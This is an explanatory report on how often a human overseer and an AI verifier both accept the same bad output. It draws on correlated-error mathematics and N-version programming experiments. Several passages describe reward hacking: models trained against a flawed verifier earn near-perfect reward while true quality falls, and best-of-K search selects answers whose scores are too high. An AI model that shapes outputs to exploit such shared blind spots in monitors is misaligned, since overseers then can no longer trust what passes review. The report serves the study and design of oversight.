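# When one manipulation fools both a human overseer and an AI verifier

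## What joint failure means and how it is calculated

Companies that build and use AI systems often have both a person and another model check an output, such as an answer, a program or a proposed action, in the hope that one will notice what the other misses. Joint failure occurs when a bad output gets past both. This can happen by accident, because some mistakes are hard for anyone to see. It can also happen because the output was shaped to pass, whether by a person trying to deceive, a model that has learned what evaluators approve of, or a procedure that generates many answers and keeps the most convincing one.

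In this report, a human overseer is a person who judges whether an AI output is correct or acceptable, and an AI verifier is any model that does the same. One common kind of AI verifier is the reward model. People mark which of two responses they prefer, and developers train the reward model to give the preferred response a higher score. They then train a language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it as an important tool for deploying recent systems. Another common kind of verifier is the LLM judge, a language model that receives an output with instructions for assessing it and returns a verdict or a score.

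People use LLMs as judges because they are cheap and fast. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) reports that LLM judges now grade benchmarks, filter training data, supply reward signals and monitor deployed systems. Training methods still depend on human judgement, according to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), even as outputs grow longer and harder for a person to assess under time pressure.

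Software companies use both human and AI review every day. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) warn that coding systems quickly produce more than people can review thoroughly. In a talk of the same title, Trębacz (2025) said that a model reviews every internal code change at OpenAI. In *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic reported that its code output per engineer grew by 200% in a year and that AI agents now review nearly every proposed change. InfoQ (2026) reported that Anthropic's tool does not approve changes, so the decision stays with human reviewers. A bad change gets through when the AI verifier raises no objection and the human reviewer approves it.

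### The joint rate

Joint false acceptance means that the human overseer and the AI verifier both accept the same bad output. Its rate, FA, is the share of bad outputs that both accept. Good outputs are excluded because accepting them is not a mistake.

Let p1 be the share of bad outputs that the human overseer wrongly accepts, and p2 the share that the AI verifier wrongly accepts. If the two err independently, the probabilities multiply and FA = p1·p2. (Engineers who run several separately written programs on one task and take a vote have leaned on the same assumption.) Where errors are not independent, the calculation needs one more quantity, the error correlation φ: the Pearson correlation between the two checkers' records of right and wrong on the same items. It is 0 when the records have no linear relation and 1 when they are identical. Gorbett and colleagues give the exact relation:

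FA = p1·p2 + φ·√(p1(1−p1))·√(p2(1−p2))

Each checker's verdict on a bad output can be treated as a variable that equals 1 for "accept" and 0 for "reject", with means p1 and p2. The covariance of the two verdicts is the probability that both are 1, minus p1·p2. It also equals their correlation, φ, times their standard deviations, which are √(p1(1−p1)) and √(p2(1−p2)). Setting the two expressions equal gives the formula for joint failure, P(both accept) = p1·p2 + φ√(p1(1−p1)p2(1−p2)). Gorbett and colleagues wrote it for two models, but the algebra holds for any two checkers, provided that φ is calculated from bad outputs alone.

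Suppose the human overseer wrongly accepts 10% of bad outputs and the AI verifier 5%. The table follows 1,000 bad outputs through both checks.

| Of 1,000 bad outputs | Independent errors (φ = 0) | φ = 0.4 | Greatest possible overlap (φ ≈ 0.69) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 5 | 31 | 50 |
| Only the human overseer accepts | 95 | 69 | 50 |
| Only the AI verifier accepts | 45 | 19 | 0 |
| Both reject | 855 | 881 | 900 |

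Joint failure is 0.5% with independent errors, about 3.1% at φ = 0.4, and 5% at most. The two error rates alone don't show which column applies. A φ of 0.4 is plausible, since Shi and colleagues measured 0.41 between people and models, though over all their items, good and bad together. At φ = 0.4, the AI verifier accepts 31 of the 100 bad outputs that fooled the person, which are the ones the person needs it to catch, compared with 5 in 100 of bad outputs generally.

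The 5% ceiling is one of the Fréchet bounds, which limit how far two events of known probability can overlap:

max(0, p1 + p2 − 1) ≤ FA ≤ min(p1, p2)

The two checks cannot fail together more often than the better one fails overall. Their joint failure rate can be as low as zero unless their individual error rates add up to more than 100%, in which case some joint failures are unavoidable. If an attack gets 70% of a set of bad outputs past people and 60% of the same set past a model, at least 30% must have passed both. Very high error rates can therefore establish joint failure without a correlation figure, but we can infer little about it from two modest rates.

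The ceiling also limits φ, because two checkers with different error rates cannot fail on exactly the same cases. At error rates of 10% and 5%, φ cannot exceed about 0.69, so a φ of 0.4 is about 58% of the maximum.

A less correlated checker is not always the better choice. Replacing the AI verifier in the example with one whose errors correlate half as much with the person's (φ = 0.2), but which accepts 12% of bad outputs, leaves the joint rate at 3.1%.

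### What it costs to require both

Requiring both checks to accept an output is an obvious way to catch more bad outputs, but it also gives good outputs two chances to be rejected. If each check independently rejects 10% of good outputs, together they reject 19%.

If 1,000 of 10,000 outputs are bad, an AI verifier alone might let through 50 bad outputs and reject 900 good ones. If the human overseer also has a veto, and the two reviewers' errors on bad outputs have a correlation of φ = 0.4, the pair lets through 31 bad outputs and rejects 1,710 good ones. The veto stops 19 more bad outputs but loses 810 more good ones, or about 43 good outputs for each bad one. If the errors on bad outputs were independent, the veto would stop 45 bad outputs and lose 18 good ones for each. The correlation therefore more than doubles the number of good outputs lost per bad one stopped. Losing 43 good outputs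 to stop one bad one may still be worthwhile for changes to a payment system, but probably not for draft emails.

In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) show that a panel of models should require more approvals the worse a false acceptance is relative to a false rejection, and that correlation weakens the protection unanimity gives. They also let correlation differ between good and bad items. When checkers' errors are more strongly correlated on bad items, a unanimous "yes" can be weaker evidence of quality than one would expect, because the agreement then partly reflects the shared error.

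Li and Hai tested the model on 174,384 votes that 28 language models cast on four screening tasks. On their scale, average loss under majority voting was 60.25. Choosing the threshold by cost, while still assuming independence, lowered it to 52.50, and modelling the correlation lowered it further to 50.77. Most of the reduction in their data therefore came from accounting for costs. Their panels included no people, and no one was trying to get a bad item through.

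### Three routes to joint failure

The human overseer and the AI verifier may share a weakness. For instance, a plausible false premise can mislead both. Reward models learn from human preferences, so they can learn the raters' mistakes along with their good judgement. Correlated errors between models are well documented. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that errors correlate more when the models are individually accurate, come from the same developer or use the same base architecture. According to Trębacz, OpenAI's code reviewer and code generator belong to the same Codex model. Such a reviewer could well miss the generator's mistakes.

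Two checks can also be weak in different ways. A confident tone may persuade the person, while some unrelated feature of the text raises the model's score. If each accepts 60% of a set of bad outputs and their errors are independent, both accept 36%, and φ is zero. In that case, each check has to reject more bad outputs on its own, and making the checks more different from each other will not help.

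One check may also copy the other. A person who sees that the model found no problem may approve the work without looking closely. Psychologists call this automation bias. People tend to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong, and to miss problems it doesn't flag. In the OpenAI talk, Trębacz listed developers' over-reliance on the AI reviewer among the new risks, and Shi and colleagues found that raters with AI assistance corrected fewer of the model's errors. If the person repeats every verdict of the AI verifier, the human check adds nothing and the joint failure rate equals the verifier's own error rate.

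The correlation figure alone does not distinguish these routes. For example, half of a set of bad outputs might carry two unrelated tricks, one that fools the person 60% of the time and one that fools the model 60% of the time, while the other half carry no trick and fool neither. Each check then accepts 30% of the bad outputs, both accept 18%, and φ is 0.43. The checks share no weakness, so the correlation comes entirely from the source, which put both tricks into the same outputs. A source selected or optimised to pass both checks is a common adversary, and may be a person, a model or a training process.

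To separate the routes, an experimenter has to vary one feature of the output at a time and record the person's verdict before they see the model's. Even a clear overlap can be hard to explain. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared general LLM judges with a cheaper, faster kind of judge and found that both went wrong in the same places. Over-literal reading, conventions the rubric left unstated, shared training and disagreement among the human raters could all have contributed, and the data were not enough to distinguish these causes.

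### Three strengths of adversary

The values of p1, p2 and φ describe one collection of bad outputs, and all three can change when the bad outputs come from a different source. Error rates from honest mistakes are therefore a poor guide to how often the checks fail when something is trying to fool them.

In the weakest case, the system makes ordinary mistakes, with no adversary and no tendency toward mistakes that pass both checks. Joint failure then depends on how hard those mistakes happen to be for the overseer and the verifier to see.

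Generating many outputs and keeping the one that scores best on a check favours errors that the check misses, even if no output is intended to deceive. Suppose 20% of a model's answers are good, and a check accepts 90% of good answers and 5% of bad ones. Then 18% of accepted answers are bad (0.04 out of 0.22), and drawing more samples does not change that share. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) derives a general asymmetry in which false rejections only slow the search for an acceptable answer, while false acceptances permanently limit how good the accepted answers can be.

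When the check gives scores instead of a yes or no, a longer search can make matters worse, because the top-scoring answer tends to be one whose score is too high. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) bounds the expected overstatement in the top score among K candidates by a term that grows with √(log K). Going from 10 candidates to 1,000 raises that term by a factor of about 1.7. Averaging several judges' scores removes the errors peculiar to each judge, but errors they all share remain, and the search can still select answers that score too high because of them.

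*Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a related effect in mathematics. The researchers grouped problems by how many attempts a model needed to produce at least one answer that an automatic verifier passed and one that it failed. Human experts then re-examined a sample of the passed answers. They judged 28% wrong on problems that needed two attempts, 35% on those that needed three or four, and 49% on those that needed five to eight. An answer that passes only after repeated failures deserves more suspicion than one that passes early, even though the verifier gives both the same verdict.

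The strongest adversary is training or optimisation against a check, which makes whatever earns acceptance more frequent at each step. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) studied this in a setting where the true quality of an explanation could be computed exactly. One of its flawed verifiers could not detect padding, so it favoured explanations that cited everything over precise ones. Before any training, it preferred the worse of two explanations about 21% of the time. Models trained against it earned nearly perfect reward, while the true quality of their explanations fell below what the reward indicated.

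Training against a leaky check does not always make a model exploit it more. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small code models (1 to 1.5 billion parameters) using a set of software tests as the reward. The tests accepted certain wrong programs every time, and such errors do not average out over training as random ones do. But the share of rewarded programs that were wrong was at its long-run level from the first steps and did not grow over 400 steps. The untrained models were already producing the same wrong outputs. Zhang interprets this as selection among existing errors rather than learned exploitation, and makes no claim about larger models or longer runs. So when a bad output passes a check during training, the model may not have learned it from training.

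### What counts as evidence

To show joint failure directly, researchers have to give both checks the same items, know which items are bad, and record both verdicts for each item. Shi and colleagues did this with 3,957 items that had reference answers, collecting 35,613 judgements from 416 people alongside the models' answers. Anyone can fill in the four rows of the table above from records like these.

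Known truth is the hardest of these to get, and the checks themselves cannot supply it. Afrin and Shihab prove that scores alone cannot reveal an error common to all judges. If something unrelated to quality raises every score by the same amount, the result looks exactly like better quality. A stricter check is only a partial substitute for known truth. Zhang examined 2,821 cases in which a program had passed the original tests but failed a much larger set, and could confirm that the code was wrong in just under half of them. Errors in the reference answers also inflate the apparent correlation between checkers, because one wrong label makes two correct checkers look as if they failed together.

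When a study reports only separate error rates, we can only put Fréchet bounds on the joint failure rate, though these are occasionally enough. In the hardest group of problems that Rao and colleagues studied, human experts rejected 49% of the answers the automatic verifier had passed, while one LLM judge rejected 12.6%. If the experts were right, the judge accepted at least 36.4 of every 49 wrong answers, even if every answer it rejected was wrong. The judge and the verifier were therefore both fooled on at least about three quarters of those wrong answers. With error rates of 10% and 5%, the bounds are less informative, because they allow any joint failure rate from 0% to 5%.

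## Programs written separately that fail on the same inputs

In the 1980s, software engineers collected this kind of evidence by running separately written programs on the same inputs, checking every answer against a known correct one, and counting how often several programs were wrong at once. No program had access to another's answers, so none could copy a mistake. Any joint failures beyond those expected by chance had to come from the problem, the specification or the programmers' habits.

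### The promise of N-version programming

Engineers protect hardware by duplicating it, so that a spare can take over when a part wears out. Duplicating a program does not protect against design mistakes, because every copy contains the same mistakes and fails on the same inputs (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, *Modelling software design diversity*, 2001).

Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed N-version programming in the late 1970s. Several teams each write a program from the same specification without consulting one another. All the programs run on every input, and a voting mechanism outputs the majority's answer. With three programs, a mistake in one doesn't change the result as long as the other two are right.

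The gain is large if failures are independent. If each of three programs fails with probability p, at least two fail together with probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

For programs that fail once in 1,000 inputs, the vote would fail about three times in a million, more than 300 times less often. Some advocates concluded that the individual programs need not be very good. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) mentions a suggestion that customers could buy them by mail order from hobbyists.

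By then aircraft makers and railways were using pairs of programs. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by more than a set amount. Swedish State Railways used two programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red if the programs disagreed. Both arrangements resemble one in which a human overseer and an AI verifier each have a veto.

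Avizienis acknowledged that the method depended on the conjecture that people working independently will rarely make errors that coincide. Nobody had tested this conjecture rigorously.

### The Knight–Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson had 27 students each write the same program in Pascal, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. The program uses up to 100 radar points to decide whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. It checks fifteen geometric conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given size, and combines the results. An earlier experiment had exposed ambiguities in the specification, so Knight and Leveson rewrote it before giving it to the students.

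Each student received fifteen worked examples for debugging. A program entered the experiment once it had passed 200 random tests. The tests were different for each program, because a common set would have tended to filter out the faults that the programs shared.

Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully tested reference program. Each program had to produce 241 values per input, and a single wrong value counted as a failure. They estimated that a million such inputs would correspond to about twenty years of real use.

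Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, the average program failed on about 700 inputs, and the worst failed on 9,656, just under 1%. But 1,255 inputs caused at least two programs to fail, and two of those inputs caused eight to fail.

To see how surprising that is, let p1 to p27 be the programs' individual failure rates. If failures are independent, the probabilities that no program fails on a given input and that exactly one does are

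P0 = (1 − p1)(1 − p2) … (1 − p27)

P1 = P0 · [p1/(1 − p1) + p2/(1 − p2) + … + p27/(1 − p27)]

The probability that two or more fail is then 1 − P0 − P1. Over a million inputs, this gives about 127 joint failures, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post that reanalyses the data. The observed 1,255 is about 100 standard deviations higher (z = 100.51); a z of 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level. The post notes that the test's approximation is poor for probabilities close to zero, but the gap is too large for this to matter. The discrepancy is proportionally even larger for failures of three or more programs. At the same failure rates, these would be expected on less than one of the million inputs, but they occurred on 704.

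Knight and Leveson traced the failures to 45 faults, about half of which involved more than one program. Some of the faults confined to one program were simple mistakes. For example, one student used the wrong index in a function call, which made the program fail 1,297 times.

The shared faults were mostly subtler. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles. This is true in exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, and in borderline cases the rounding changed the answer. The fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but it made two programs fail on the same input only eight times.

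Another shared fault arose in testing whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by measuring the angle at one of the points. If the points are on a line, the angle is zero when the other two are on the same side and 180 degrees when they are on opposite sides. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. This made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, and all 37 were among the 231. On this fault alone, φ between the two programs is 0.40, the highest value that those failure rates allow. A moderate φ can therefore mean that the weaker checker catches none of the stronger one's failures.

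The common faults turned up at both universities, so shared teaching does not explain the pattern. One participant with more than ten years of professional experience wrote a program whose failures correlated with those of a program by a student who had none. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) later found that programs with apparently different errors also failed together, because certain special cases cause trouble in several parts of the solution. Eckhardt and Lee's 1985 probability model predicts excess joint failures whenever some inputs are harder than others.

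### The dispute over the result

Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, criticised the experiment for years. Knight and Leveson answered them point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics' main complaint was that the students had worked casually, with no prescribed method, so the experiment had not tested N-version programming. Knight and Leveson replied that they had followed the method as Avizienis had published it, and that their programs were better than the critics' own. Their average program failed on 0.07% of inputs, compared with 27% in one of Kelly's experiments. They conceded that this comparison may be unfair, because Kelly might have picked difficult test cases.

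Joseph also thought that 200 acceptance tests were far too few. The students had tested their programs before that stage, but the objection is partly valid, because a program with a fault that affects 231 inputs in a million will pass 200 random tests about 95% of the time. But more testing might not have solved the problem. Knight and Leveson cite a study by Shimeall and Leveson in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused correlated failures. They suggest that testers tend to overlook the same cases as programmers.

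The critics had evidence from an experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles, in which six teams wrote flight-control software in six programming languages. The researchers removed 82 faults before acceptance and found only one identical pair among them. Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults measures the wrong thing, because different faults can make programs fail on the same input. The Los Angeles researchers had not reported joint failures, and their 64-page specification prescribed the algorithms in such detail that the programs could differ very little.

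Another objection, from Joseph, was that a vote gives a wrong answer only if a majority of the programs produce the *same* wrong answer. If two programs are wrong in different ways, the disagreement is visible. Knight and Leveson replied that a system which produces no answer has failed too. Joseph's distinction seems fair for equipment that can stop safely. It doesn't help when two checkers can only answer "accept" or "reject", because if both are wrong about a bad output, both have accepted it.

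A larger experiment soon supported Knight and Leveson. For Eckhardt and colleagues' *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (1991), sixty programmers at four universities wrote twenty versions of an aerospace program. The researchers, who included both Kelly and Knight, also found that the versions did not fail independently.

So Knight and Leveson were right that independence did not hold for the program they studied, which was all they had claimed. They advised against relying on independence where lives were at stake. The critics had a stronger case when they argued that careful development reduces shared faults. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, reports that a later flight-control experiment, with stricter coordination and much more testing, ended with about 0.05 faults per 1,000 lines of code. The Knight–Leveson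 programs had about 3 per 1,000 lines.

### Ambiguous specifications and hidden errors

Knight and Leveson did not think their specification caused the shared faults in their experiment, but in several other experiments the specification was the main source of such faults. Bishop describes a reactor-protection experiment in which only 12 of 104 faults came from the specification. Acceptance testing removed most of the others, and the specification accounted for 10 of the 18 faults that remained at the end.

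Teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a program for a nuclear reactor protection system. When they tested the finished programs against each other, every fault they found came from an omission or ambiguity in the requirements. Five of these faults occurred in only one program, because the teams had filled the gaps differently, and two occurred in two programs. Unclear instructions can therefore lead people to make different mistakes as well as the same one.

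Keeping teams apart may even make errors in the requirements harder to find. Airbus used separately written software on the A320, A330 and A340. Littlewood and colleagues report that Boeing decided against it for the 777 because it would have restricted communication between software engineers and system engineers. Boeing regarded that communication as an important defence against requirements errors.

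Bishop also identifies a way for programs to fail together without sharing a mistake. Suppose an output is "true" if any one of several conditions is true. An error in one condition stays hidden unless all the others are false. On inputs where they are false, the error shows up in every program that got that condition wrong.

Suppose the other conditions are all false on a share P0 of inputs, and two programs make independent internal errors at rates a and b. The programs visibly fail at rates aP0 and bP0, so if their visible failures were independent, they would fail together at a rate of abP0². They actually fail together at a rate of abP0, which is higher by a factor of 1/P0. If P0 is 5%, the actual rate is twenty times the rate under independence.

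The missile specification contains many steps of this kind, and Bishop suggests that it may be something of a worst case. This seriously qualifies the size of the excess Knight and Leveson found, but doesn't explain all of it, since the forgotten 180-degree case was a real shared mistake.

### Whether voting still pays

Correlated failures reduce the benefit of voting but don't necessarily remove it. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, averaged failure rates over every possible set of three programs from the Knight–Leveson experiment. A single program failed on about 698 inputs in a million and a majority vote of three failed on about 37, a 19-fold improvement. If the programs had failed independently, their individual rates imply that the vote would have failed on about one input in a million, an improvement of more than 600-fold.

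Les Hatton argued in 1997 that, even with shared failures, a developer on a fixed budget would do better to build three ordinary programs and take a vote among their outputs than to spend everything on one excellent program. He also expected the advantage to grow as programs became more reliable.

Littlewood and colleagues challenged that expectation. They removed the worst Knight–Leveson programs one at a time, to imitate better development, and recalculated the benefit of voting. It fell from 19-fold to 7-fold after four removals, then rose unevenly to as much as 92-fold, which on the whole favours Hatton. Data from the NASA experiment supported the opposite conclusion. Voting made the system only two to five times more reliable in test conditions where a single program failed fewer than 100 times in a million, but 64 and 12 times more reliable where single programs failed on 0.6% and 2.9%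 of inputs.

Littlewood and colleagues acknowledge that neither experiment was designed to answer this question. They conclude that dependence between programs' failures can rise or fall as the programs improve, and that a developer can't easily tell in advance which will happen. There is some evidence that it rises for language models, since Kim, Garg and colleagues found that errors correlate more when the models are individually accurate.

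### Coding agents repeat the experiment

Cost long held back research of this kind, because writing N programs costs roughly N times as much as writing one. Coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code, have made extra versions cheap. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus used them to repeat the Knight–Leveson experiment in June 2026 (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*). They gave the original specification to 23 models running in five coding systems, and asked each for a Pascal, a Python and a Rust version.

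Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed 200 random tests. Twelve produced no finished program, five programs crashed, and four gave a wrong answer. The table compares the 48 passing programs with the students' programs. All failure counts are per million inputs.

| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
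| Failures of the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Average failures of a single program | about 700 | 387 |
| Joint failures expected under independence | 127 | 115 |
| Joint failures observed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Average failures of a vote of three | 37 | 131 |

The agents' programs were individually more reliable than the students', but groups of three agent programs failed more often than groups of three student programs. This comparison is rough because the two experiments may have drawn their random inputs differently. Even so, voting improved reliability about 19-fold for the students' programs and about 3-fold for the agents', a difference that needs explaining.

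The agents' failures were concentrated. The published totals fit exactly if 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs and two others both failed on a further 10. The 48 programs can form 17,296 groups of three. Of these, 5,406 include at least two of the 18, and 46 include both of the other two. This leaves 11,844 groups that never fail, and the average across all groups is 130.99 failures. Both numbers match those Ron and colleagues report.

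Most of the failures came from calculating the wrong circle. Two of the fifteen conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. To check this, a program needs the smallest circle that contains all three points, called the minimum enclosing circle. Many programs instead calculated the circumcircle, which passes through all three points. The two are the same unless the points form an obtuse triangle, in which case the circumcircle is larger.

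A circle of radius 5 centred on (5, 0) contains the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), but their circumcircle has a radius of 13. If the permitted radius is 6, a program that uses the circumcircle will incorrectly report that the points do not fit.

Changing the programming language did not prevent the mistake. Ron and colleagues counted 419 joint failures within each language. If the programs had failed independently, there would have been about 24 for Python, 5 for Rust and 3 for Pascal. Shape of Code's recount gave somewhat different figures but also showed a large excess. The mistake also appeared in programs from several vendors' systems. The exception was OpenAI's Codex, whose 11 admitted programs had no failures. No pair that included one of them would have failed together in this test, although nobody could have known that beforehand.

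Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That explanation better fits a smaller group of faults, where the specification left open which of two methods programs should use to measure an angle. Both methods are correct in exact arithmetic, but they can give different answers under the specification's rounding rule. Programs by Gemini 3.1 Pro used a different method from the reference program and failed in borderline cases. The requirement about circles, by contrast, seems clear enough, and the agents that got it wrong made a mathematical mistake, much as the students had.

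The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, which the researchers regard as strong evidence that voting among agent-written programs is useful. Much of the fall comes from one program that failed 10,469 times. Those failures account for 218 of the 387, and in a group of three the other two programs outvoted nearly all of them. Without that program, the average would be 173 for a single program and about 123 for a group of three.

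Voting only slightly reduced failures from the shared mistake. On the 419 inputs, a randomly chosen program had a 37.5% chance of being wrong, and a group of three had a 31% chance. In the worst groups, the vote was wrong on all 419 inputs. If more than half of the programs had made the mistake, voting would have made failure on those inputs more likely.

The experiment covers one specification, and each combination of system, model and language produced only one program. A second run would probably give different counts. The models also had overlapping training data, so they may have learned the same shortcuts.

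### Limits of the comparison with human and AI checks

In all these experiments, the researchers used a fixed specification and treated one answer to each input as correct. A person or a model reviewing an essay or a code change often has to decide what "acceptable" means, which leaves more room for the two to disagree and for both to misread the task in the same way.

The programs were also much more alike than a person and a language model are. They all carried out the same calculation in explicit steps, and each program always gave the same answer to the same input, whereas a tired reviewer may approve something they would reject when rested. We therefore can't infer from the experiments how large φ is between a human overseer and an AI verifier.

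The inputs were also random. The circle mistake affected 419 inputs in a million, so it made any two of the 18 programs fail together only about 0.04% of the time. An adversary who could choose inputs that trigger the mistake could make the same two programs fail together every time.

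## Why separate checks fail together, and what an adversary adds

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed that how much more often separately written programs fail together than they would if their failures were independent depends on how much the inputs differ in difficulty. A later version of their model allows the two programs to have different weaknesses, which makes it closer to the case of a human overseer and an AI verifier.

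### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee imagine many programmers each writing a program for the same specification. The difficulty function θ(x) is the share of these programs that fail on input x. If θ(x) is 0.3, a randomly chosen program has a 30% chance of failing on x.

Developing two programs independently amounts to drawing two at random from the population. On a given input x, their failures are independent, since learning that the first program failed does not change the chance that the second will. Both therefore fail on x with probability θ(x)².

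In practice nobody knows which input will come next, so we have to average over the inputs that occur in use. A single program then fails with probability E[θ], and two programs fail together with probability E[θ²]. The variance of θ is E[θ²] − E[θ]², so

P(both fail) = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

The first term is the joint failure rate under independence. The second is the excess, and it can't be negative. It is zero only if every input that occurs in use is equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

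They illustrate this with two similar coins. Each coin has a 40% chance of landing tails under one condition and a 60% chance under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of the 25% expected if they were independent. A tail on the first coin makes the 60% condition more likely, which raises the odds of a tail on the second.

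The excess can be much larger for software, where most inputs are easy and a few are hard. Littlewood and colleagues give an invented example with five possible inputs. One accounts for 99% of use and never causes a failure, while the difficulty of the other four ranges from 0.1 to 0.7. A random program fails 0.58% of the time. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together about 0.003% of the time. In the example they fail together 0.37% of the time, about 110 times as often. When one program fails, the other has a 64% chance of failing too.

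For two programs from the same population, the error correlation follows directly from the difficulty function:

φ = Var(θ) / (E[θ](1 − E[θ]))

In the five-input example, φ is 0.64 even though the programs are right more than 99% of the time, so a low failure rate is not evidence that programs fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation coefficient could describe how the chance of joint failure varies between inputs, so they used a function instead.

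Uneven difficulty also makes voting less effective, even if no input makes most of the programs fail. In one hypothetical case, the average program failed on two inputs in 10,000. Eckhardt and Lee calculated that keeping the vote's failure rate below one in a billion inputs would take 17 programs, whereas five would be enough if the programs failed independently.

These results are all averages over the pairs or groups of programs that might have been written, so two particular programs can fail on completely different inputs without contradicting the model, just as two heads in a row don't show that a coin is biased.

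### Checkers with different weaknesses

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered what happens when the two programs come from different populations. A manager might, for instance, require one team to use a different programming language or testing method from the other. Engineers call this forced diversity. Each method has its own difficulty function, θA or θB, and on input x both programs fail with probability θA(x)θB(x). Averaging over inputs gives

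P(both fail) = E[θA]·E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance is positive if the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. It can also be zero or, unlike a variance, negative. If it is negative, the two programs fail together less often than independent programs would.

Suppose there are two equally common kinds of input. Method A fails on 9% of the first kind and 1% of the second, and method B does the reverse, so each fails 5% of the time overall. Two programs written with method A fail together on 0.41% of inputs, compared with 0.25% if their failures were independent. A program written with method A and one written with method B fail together on only 0.09%.

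Different methods can help even if the covariance is positive. Because (θA − θB)² is never negative, the joint failure rate of a mixed pair is no higher than the average of the rates for a pair of A programs and a pair of B programs. But if B is much less reliable than A, two A programs may be better. Littlewood and colleagues add that the advantage doesn't always extend to majority votes. Three equally reliable methods can have difficulty functions that make a mixed vote worse than a vote among programs from a single method.

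The evidence for negative covariance is thin. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation between methods in the Knight–Leveson data and a negative one in an experiment with deliberately planted errors. Establishing the negative result took 13 programs from one method and 29 from the other, far more than a real project would have. Littlewood and colleagues described that experiment as rather contrived and saw no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application.

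Even two obviously different checks may not fail independently. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Design Diversity*, discuss reactor protection systems in which one channel measures temperature and the other pressure. They conclude that the channels' failures will probably still be positively correlated, because situations that are hard for one design team may also be hard for the other. A person and a language model differ much more than two such channels, but that alone does not make their errors independent.

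Some evidence from programming is encouraging. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) compared programs written by people and by language models and found that the two groups often failed different test cases. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, increased the variety among the models' programs but did not change the benefit of combining them with human programs. However, writing a program is a different task from judging one, so we can't conclude from these results that people and models also overlook different errors as reviewers.

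### The model applied to a person and an AI verifier

To apply the model to review, treat each bad output as an input and each false acceptance as a failure. Let θH(x) be the probability that a human overseer accepts bad output x, and θM(x) the probability that the AI verifier does. (Researchers have used the model in a similar way for radiologists who read mammograms with computer prompts.) The joint false acceptance rate is then

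FA = E[θH]·E[θM] + Cov(θH, θM)

The formula assumes that the person judges without seeing the AI verifier's verdict.

Suppose there are three kinds of bad output. Most are plain errors, which both checks usually catch. Some are fluent, plausible falsehoods, which often mislead both. The rest exploit weak spots that only the AI verifier has. The figures below are invented.

| Kind of bad output | Share of bad outputs | Human overseer accepts | AI verifier accepts | Both accept | Joint failures per 1,000 bad outputs |
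|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain errors | 80% | 5% | 5% | 0.25% | 2 |
| Fluent falsehoods | 10% | 60% | 60% | 36% | 36 |
| AI-only weak spots | 10% | 5% | 65% | 3.25% | 3 |
| All bad outputs | 100% | 10.5% | 16.5% | 4.1% | 41 |

Multiplying the two overall failure rates gives a joint failure rate of 1.7%, but the actual rate is 4.1%. The covariance accounts for the difference. Although the error correlation is only 0.21, fluent falsehoods cause 87% of the joint failures while making up a tenth of the bad outputs.

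Adding another reviewer of the same kind helps less than expected. A second human overseer with the same weaknesses would accept 10.5% of ordinary bad outputs, but 53% of the bad outputs that passed the first two checks, because most of these are fluent falsehoods.

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) analyses this effect for a series of AI checks that must all accept an answer. In one example, half of the candidate answers are wrong, each check accepts 30% of wrong answers on average, and two checks of the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. After five checks, about 0.24% of the accepted answers would be wrong if the checks were independent, but 4.7% are wrong with the correlation. After ten checks, the figures are 0.0006% and 1.8%. If the checks can never catch certain errors, adding more checks cannot reduce the share of wrong answers below a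 fixed level. If the checks also reject some good answers, adding more can eventually make the accepted set worse.

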